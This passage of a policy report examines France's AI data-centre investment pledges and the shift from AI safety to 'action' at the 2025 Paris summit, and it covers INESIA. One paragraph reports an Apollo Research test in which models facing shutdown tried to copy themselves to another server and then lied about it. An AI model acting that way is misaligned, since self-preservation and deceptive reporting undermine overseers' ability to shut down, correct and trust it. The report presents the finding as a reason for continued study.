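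Neither of the government's 2026 updates gives a figure for new data-centre capacity in service. The biggest sites can have contributed little, since the first phase of Fouju is due in 2028 and the fast-track connections are due at about the same time. Among the smaller projects, Mistral expected its data centre to open within months of the summit, and Fluidstack said its supercomputer would be operating by 2026, but the government's figures do not confirm that either met its target.

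After almost two years, the clearest progress was in finding land and reserving power. That is a reasonable and necessary step for projects of this size, but most of the €109 billion had yet to be spent.

### The pledges of 2026

On 1 June 2026 the government reported €93 billion of pledges across all sectors at that year's Choose France summit. Nearly half came from SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, which promised €45 billion for 3.1 GW of data centres by 2031 at Dunkirk, Le Bosquel and Bouchain, in the Hauts-de-France region. SoftBank may eventually invest up to €75 billion for 5 GW around the country.

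Nachez (2026), in *Choose France 2026*, calls €45 billion of SoftBank's pledge a firm contractual commitment and the other €30 billion conditional on the first phase succeeding. The government describes the €45 billion only as an "initial investment". Nachez also treats the €93 billion total as the sum of the pledges' maximum amounts, but SoftBank's full €75 billion and the new pledges from Brookfield, MGX and the cloud company Nebius would already come to about €100 billion. The government must therefore have counted SoftBank at €45 billion.

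*France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges* (Chang, 2026) gives a higher total for AI and data centres alone. That figure probably uses the ceilings.

French companies had their own edition of Choose France on 23 November 2026. The announcements totalled €42.5 billion for 273 projects, but only €14.9 billion of this was new. Most of it had little to do with AI, and the largest project was the €9.5 billion modernisation of the Paris airports, as Xinhua reported in *France : 14,9 milliards d'euros de nouveaux investissements annoncés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *Choose France* (2026) highlights two data-centre projects. Orange and the asset manager Morrison plan a €3 billion joint venture with 400 MW of capacity, partly using Orange's existing sites. Calcore plans a €110 million centre in Normandy that will run on electricity from a biomass plant, but the government's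 press pack gives neither its computing capacity nor an opening date.

### How much of the money is new?

The headline totals from the 2025 AI summit and the two international Choose France summits that followed add up to €243 billion, with some money counted more than once.

The clearest overlap is in Choose France 2025, which announced €40.8 billion. The government acknowledged that €20.8 billion of this came from three pledges already made at the AI summit. The amounts match Brookfield's €10 billion for Cambrai, €8.5 billion for the first phase of Fouju and €2.3 billion from Digital Realty. Removing them lowers the combined total to about €222 billion, which still includes factories, warehouses and other projects outside AI.

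The government said that the €109 billion came on top of €7 billion of AI pledges from the 2024 Choose France summit, but the Amazon and Equinix pledges, worth about €1.8 billion, appear in both lists.

The 2026 total of €93 billion seems to involve less double counting, since it appears to include only the €10 billion that Brookfield added when it raised its overall plan from €20 billion to €30 billion. The €7.5 billion from MGX and Bpifrance for a second campus is doubtful. The framework agreement between France and the Emirates allows for up to €50 billion, and AFP puts the cost of Fouju alone at €50 billion. Unless Fouju uses all of it, the €7.5 billion may be part of the original pledge rather than new money.

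### The cost per gigawatt

Dividing the pledges by the capacity they are meant to pay for gives very different results:

| Project | Pledge (€ billion) | Planned capacity (GW) | € billion per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fouju campus | 50 | 1.4 | 36 |
| Nebius, Béthune | over 8 | 0.24 | 33 |
| SoftBank, first phase | 45 | 3.1 | 14.5 |
| SoftBank, full plan | up to 75 | 5 | 15 |
| Brookfield, Cambrai | over 10 | up to 1 | 10 |
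| Orange and Morrison | 3 | 0.4 | 7.5 |

According to the DeepLearning.AI article, a complete AI data centre usually costs roughly $50 billion per gigawatt, or about €43 billion at mid-2026 exchange rates. The Fouju and Nebius projects are not far below that. Nebius sells computing directly to customers, so it has to buy the chips itself. The budgets for the cheaper projects probably cover the buildings, electrical equipment and cooling, while tenants supply the chips.

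If so, SoftBank's €45 billion covers only part of the cost. Filling 3.1 GW with equipment at the benchmark price would bring the total to about €135 billion, and others would have to provide the remaining €90 billion. Comparing pledges in euros can also be misleading, because €8 billion from Nebius would produce a very different amount of computing capacity from €8 billion spent by a company that builds empty halls.

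### Power, neighbours and jobs

Chang reports warnings from officials and investors that grid constraints and slow approvals could delay the 2026 projects. The government has responded with the fast-track procedure, which covered five sites by 2026 with a combined initial capacity of 3.8 GW. The procedure should work well for those sites, but it does much less for the other developers in the queue. A national surplus of electricity also does not help a site whose local line is full.

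The data centre campus planned in Fouju, a village of 650 people, has met local opposition. The plans include 11 buildings, 20 metres high, and 613 backup generators. The regional environmental authority estimated the campus's power consumption at 850 MW. Residents worry about noise and building work, and environmentalists about pollution from the generators, the chemicals in the cooling systems and a local hotspot in summer. The regional branch of France Nature Environnement, a federation of environmental groups, launched the GreenVoice petition *Non au projet de DataCenter de Fouju (77) !*, and opponents have brought six legal challenges, according to Blot's *Réduire l'empreinte environnementale et climatique d'un méga centre de données*.

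The mayor, Jonathan Wochenmayer, answers that the site is 2.8 kilometres from the village and will bring less traffic than the alternatives. It should also bring millions of euros a year to a municipality with an annual budget of €650,000. He concedes that there is no plan to reuse all the heat.

The projects will create few permanent jobs for their size. SoftBank expects 900 people to operate its first €45 billion of data centres, or one job for every €50 million. At Nebius, the figure is about one for every €67 million. SoftBank also expects 8,600 construction jobs, and its partner Schneider Electric plans to employ 350 people at a factory in Dunkirk making prefabricated parts for data centres. These jobs are useful in a region that has lost a lot of industry, but they are a weak reason to build data centres. The better argument is that French companies and researchers need the computing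 power, though this depends on who gets to use it.

### Chips and ownership

The government presents the data centres as a way to make France less dependent on others, but the AI chips, the most valuable equipment in them, will be imported, mostly from Nvidia.

France has some of the supply chain. In October 2026 the computer maker Bull opened an €80 million extension to its factory in Angers, the only supercomputer factory in Europe, as Boero reported in *On ne pouvait pas décaler* (2026). The extension doubles the site's capacity and makes room for a partnership with Foxconn of Taiwan to produce AI servers. Several French companies, including SiPearl and VSora, are designing processors. France can therefore earn more from each data centre, but it will still build servers around American chips for some time.

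Most of the owners are also foreign, with investors from outside France accounting for more than four-fifths of the amounts in the table of summit pledges. The entrepreneur Tariq Krim warned that a badly negotiated deal could leave Abu Dhabi "in a dominant position", according to the start-up news site Sifted. Sifted also noted that France and the Emirates had not disclosed the exact terms of their deal. The think tank Institut Thomas More (2025) complained more broadly that spectacular announcements under Macron had not always led to results, while France's digital dependence grew.

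Yann Lechelle, who runs the government-backed French AI company Probabl, made the main counter-argument. He told Sifted that outside money is "almost a necessity" because Europe has an investment gap of about €800 billion, and that Emirati capital at least reduces reliance on American investors. He hoped the contracts would leave control with whoever provides the land and energy.

A data centre in France is subject to French law and depends on the French grid, which gives the state more influence over it than over one in Virginia. Location does not determine who can rent the chips, at what price, or who gets priority when they are scarce. At Fouju, Bpifrance and Mistral are partners and may have some say in these decisions. In SoftBank's project, Schneider Electric's announced role is to manufacture equipment. The government presents the Orange venture as a contribution to European digital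 sovereignty, but the venture's capacity is about an eighth of SoftBank's first phase, and Orange's partner, Morrison, is a New Zealand company.

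## From safety to action: the change of framing and its limits

The two international AI summits before Paris focused mainly on the harm that the most capable AI systems could do. The Paris summit moved from this safety framing to an action framing, which put investment, adoption, public benefit and access first and treated safety as one theme among several.

### What Bletchley Park and Seoul asked for

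The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including France, the United States and China, agreed on a declaration that was mostly about "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best of the day. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warned that people might misuse these models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and that developers might fail to keep them under control. Either could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Governments promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in response. They asked developers to test their systems and be open about dangerous capabilities.

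The Seoul summit of May 2024 made these requests more specific and set the French summit as the deadline. An international panel of scientists was to finish the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on the risks of advanced AI. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU planned to define the point at which a model's risks become severe, for instance because it could help someone make a chemical weapon or could evade human oversight. They hoped to have proposals ready before Paris, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

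Sixteen companies, including Mistral, also promised to publish safety frameworks by then. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (archived by AGORA, 2024), each company was to state what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. If it could not, it would not develop or release the model. The promises were voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds.

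The Seoul summit had already started to move away from the safety framing. Its organisers dropped "safety" from the name, and leaders added innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety.

### What changed in Paris

The French organisers named the summit the AI Action Summit and divided it into five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. They placed safety under trust. The French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* promised work on cybersecurity, information manipulation and serious risks from malicious use, and a review of companies' voluntary commitments. Its section on trust did not mention AI escaping human control.

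The organisers expected more than a thousand people from companies and civil society. The guests included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD and Jamie Dimon of the bank JPMorgan, according to USISPF's *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025). A separate Business Day was held at Station F, a large start-up campus. Pichai told the summit that "the biggest risk could be missing out", as Axios reported in *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025).

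The safety work scheduled in Seoul for the Paris summit got little attention. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk who attended, wrote in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British think tank RUSI, that the International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room. Participants hastily booked hotels around the city to present company safety frameworks or research on new security threats. Another RUSI commentary, *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, describes banners in the main hall that read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". It also reports that the programme had no follow-up from the companies that had made promises in Seoul, which seems to conflict with the review in the press kit.

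Both accounts come from people who wanted a safety summit. A member of the summit's steering committee describes the same change more neutrally, writing in Partnership on AI's *AI Action Summit* that France chose to move away from the safety focus and promote open innovation, sustainability and international inclusion.

### The two declarations compared

| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Paris, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
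| Main risks | Misuse, loss of control, cyberattacks, dangerous biotechnology, disinformation | Digital divides, market concentration, effects on jobs, environmental costs, unreliable information |
| Main commitments | Shared research on frontier risks; national policies based on risk; further safety summits | A platform for public interest AI; observatories for energy use and jobs; support for a UN dialogue and scientific panel |
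| Requests to developers | Test models; be open about dangerous capabilities | None; signatories "note" earlier voluntary commitments |
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | At least 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| United States and United Kingdom | Both signed | Neither signed |

The Bletchley signatories mentioned a broader range of concerns than the summit's reputation suggests, including bias, privacy, the digital divide and the needs of developing countries. Their programme of work, however, was about frontier risks.

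The statement signed in Paris has one short paragraph on safety. The signatories praised the earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety and promised to keep working on information integrity and transparency. They did not mention catastrophic harm, loss of control, the International AI Safety Report or the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose.

The number of signatories depends on the source, probably because some countries signed late. The Canadian Prime Minister's copy of the statement lists 58 countries, while Climate Action counts 61. The Canadian list has 22 of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, including China, and 36 others. The six Bletchley signatories missing from it are the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

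The British government said it refused to sign because the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address the harder questions of national security. The American reasons are less clear. Vice President JD Vance told the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety", and attacked countries that wanted burdensome regulation. But the statement contained no binding rules, so these objections do not fully explain the American refusal. Ó hÉigeartaigh's RUSI commentary mentions widespread speculation that the Trump administration disliked the language on diversity and inclusion.

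The same commentary cites a Times report that American officials wanted no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If so, they got what they wanted only on existential risk, which the French hosts had little wish to include anyway.

### The French case for the change

Bouverot, Macron's envoy, thought the debate had become too speculative. In the press kit she called for "a shift from science fiction to reality", and she told AFP that "we don't want to spend our time talking only about the risks", as The News International reported. Her position was in line with the AI Commission's report. She did not dismiss every danger, and has since warned about AI's effects on children's self-esteem and mental health, according to Context's *Act now to shield children from AI, says French envoy*.

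Bouverot also said before the summit that there was no evidence of AI escaping human control. That claim was too strong. In December 2024 Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had reported that leading models sometimes tried to copy themselves to another server when they faced shutdown in a fictional scenario, and that some then gave deceptive accounts of what they had done. The attempts failed and the situation was artificial, so the experiment did not show that a deployed system would do the same, but it was a reason to keep studying the question.

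The second French argument was about market power. Macron described AI as a matter of "sovereignty and strategic independence" in his preface to the press kit. At the summit he said, "We do not want any subjugation", according to The Express Tribune's *France's Macron calls for equal access to AI for all nations* (2025). *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024) traces this argument to French officials' fear that governments would use extreme risks to justify rules that only the dominant American companies could afford to follow. The AI Commission had objected to an American order that made cloud providers report when foreigners trained powerful models on their machines.

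Testing and paperwork burden a small company more than Google, but the Seoul commitments covered only frontier models, which few small companies build. The Paris summit also did little about market power. The signatories made avoiding market concentration a priority but agreed on no measure to achieve it, and the heads of the dominant companies were among the most prominent guests. Kak and Myers West, who direct the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of big technology companies, supported France's plans for public interest AI but expected them to fail without an equally strong effort to expose the distortions in the AI market.

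France had a stronger case when it argued that most of the world had been left out of international AI initiatives. By the organisers' count, seven countries took part in all the major ones and 119 took part in none. Only ten countries and the EU had signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul. India co-chaired the Paris summit, whose declaration had roughly twice as many signatories as Bletchley's. Pouget noted that many of these governments worried most about missing AI's benefits.

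Inviting a wider range of guests did not require less work on safety, however. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the International AI Safety Report, said he fully supported France's aim of spreading the benefits of AI, but he still wanted governments to take precautions against loss of control.

### The critics' case

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Anthropic's chief executive thanked the hosts but called the summit a missed opportunity. He asked for more urgency on three subjects: keeping democracies ahead in AI, the risks of the technology, and the economic disruption it could bring. The first also serves the interests of an American AI company, and French officials distrusted that kind of argument. The summit did more on the third than he acknowledged. He wanted governments to start by measuring AI's effects on the economy, and the signatories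 supported a network of observatories to study its effects on jobs.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, thought the Paris summit had partly undone the work of the Bletchley summit. In a Guardian interview reproduced in e-mc2.gr's *'Engine of inequality'*, he compared the mood to that of people refusing to believe in an asteroid they could already see.

Ó hÉigeartaigh made the more practical complaint that Paris interrupted work the earlier summits had supported. Companies had used those summits to present and improve their safety frameworks, and governments that otherwise distrusted each other had used them to discuss shared risks. Yet he did not want the next summit to combine safety with every other topic again. He preferred to discuss the most advanced models in smaller, separate talks that technical experts could join and the United States might accept. He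 thereby partly conceded the French point that a large, inclusive summit needs a broader agenda.

Some critics of the summit were glad that it paid less attention to human extinction. In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from existential threats but still considered the meeting a missed opportunity for global governance. A commentator in Tech Policy Press argued that talk of existential risk had distracted from more urgent dangers, such as models that help non-experts make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The British and American safety institutes were already testing new models for these dangers before companies released them.

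This last argument seems the most damaging to the French position. The organisers could have dropped the talk of extinction and kept the work on thresholds and testing, which also addresses misuse by ordinary criminals and terrorists. They had put malicious use on the agenda themselves, but the final statement contains nothing on thresholds or testing.

### What Paris produced

The summit's main result was the Current AI foundation. techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* identifies it as the public interest platform in the summit statement and names Kenya, Germany and Chile among the founding members. It is meant to support shared resources such as datasets, open models, computing power and tools for auditing AI. Bouverot expected governments to provide half of the money, and companies and philanthropists a quarter each.

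Current AI directly addresses the complaint about access. It could pay for datasets in languages that commercial developers neglect, or for scientific databases like the one that made possible AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model. It is much too small to change who dominates the market, since its initial $400 million was less than half a percent of the €109 billion pledged for France alone.

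France and two UN agencies also launched a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI. It had 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and ten countries, according to the French ecology ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). The International Energy Agency promised an observatory of AI's electricity use. Neither the observatory nor the coalition obliges anyone to use less energy, but better measurements would help, because developers and data-centre operators often do not publish the figures needed to calculate a model's emissions.

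The Paris AI Action Summit therefore produced some action on access, energy and jobs, but it added almost nothing to the safety work begun at Bletchley.

### How new was the French position?

France had resisted strict rules for advanced AI well before it hosted the summit. In November 2023, the same month it signed the Bletchley Declaration, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding obligations for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The three governments preferred codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Mistral also lobbied for softer rules, arguing that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models. Its adviser Cédric O publicly opposed the proposed rules.

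France "almost sank" the whole law, in Pouget's words, but it did not get its way. The final text requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Open models face lighter requirements unless they fall into that top group. So when France hosted the summit, it was already subject to binding rules that it had tried to weaken and that were stricter than anything agreed at Bletchley or Seoul.

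The French position had changed little since 2023, but in 2025 France was able to set the agenda, at a time when the new American administration also wanted less discussion of safety. Britain moved in a similar direction soon afterwards and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

### INESIA

France continued its safety work at home. On 31 January 2025, ten days before the summit, the government created INESIA, its AI evaluation institute. In the Seoul declaration's annex, France and other governments had promised to work together on the science of AI safety and praised efforts to create institutes of this kind.

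INESIA is a partnership between four existing public bodies rather than a new agency:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science
- LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory
- PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms for regulators

The Prime Minister's secretariat for defence and national security (SGDSN) runs the institute with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate. Its job is to study AI's systemic risks to national security, help regulators apply the law, and test the performance and reliability of models. It cannot fine companies or stop them from releasing models. The British and American institutes had a similar weakness in 2024, when they relied on voluntary arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models.

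Funding was a clearer sign of priorities. INESIA's €36 million budget was more than twice what the AI Commission had proposed for evaluation, but it was still uncommitted in mid-2025. The institute released its first publications on 7 December 2026, more than 22 months after its creation, according to Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026).

### A return to safety in 2026?

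India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit, so "safety" did not return to the name. Macron said there that protecting children from digital abuse would be one of the priorities of France's G7 presidency that year, which fits Bouverot's preference for focusing on harms that people already experience.

French industry's view of catastrophic risk had not changed. In June 2026 Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, accused his American competitors of "marketing de la peur" (fear-based marketing). He said that OpenAI and Anthropic, which were calling for regulation, wanted to stop others from catching up, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026). He may be right about their motives, but the risks could still be real. Mistral also has an obvious commercial interest in lighter rules.

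The state became more active in the autumn. On 22 September Inria announced a €13.5 million research programme under France 2030 on evaluating the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026). Macron invited researchers, practitioners and industry figures to the Élysée on 9 November for a meeting on AI security, Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports. By early December ANSSI had issued an opinion on what AI's recent advances in mathematics mean for cryptography, and INESIA's first publications followed within days.

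This is a real increase in attention, but the sums are small. Inria's programme is worth about 2% of the €655 million the government announced for AI in June. The vocabulary is also easy to misread, because the French word "sécurité" covers both protection against attackers and the safety of the system.

Misuse and national security appear to be the main concerns, since the institutions involved include ANSSI, which defends the state against cyberattacks, and the SGDSN, which coordinates defence and security policy. Dependence on foreign systems is almost as large a concern. Boursorama describes France as far behind the United States and China in building models and trying to gain influence through its expertise in security. This is a sensible strategy, since testing a leading model costs far less than building one. However, INESIA needs access to the models and has no power of its own to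 demand it.

Concern about loss of control is much less visible. Inria's programme could cover it, since more complex systems include agents that act with little supervision. INESIA's work on systemic risks could also cover it. Neither body's remit singles it out the way governments, including France's, did at Bletchley and Seoul.
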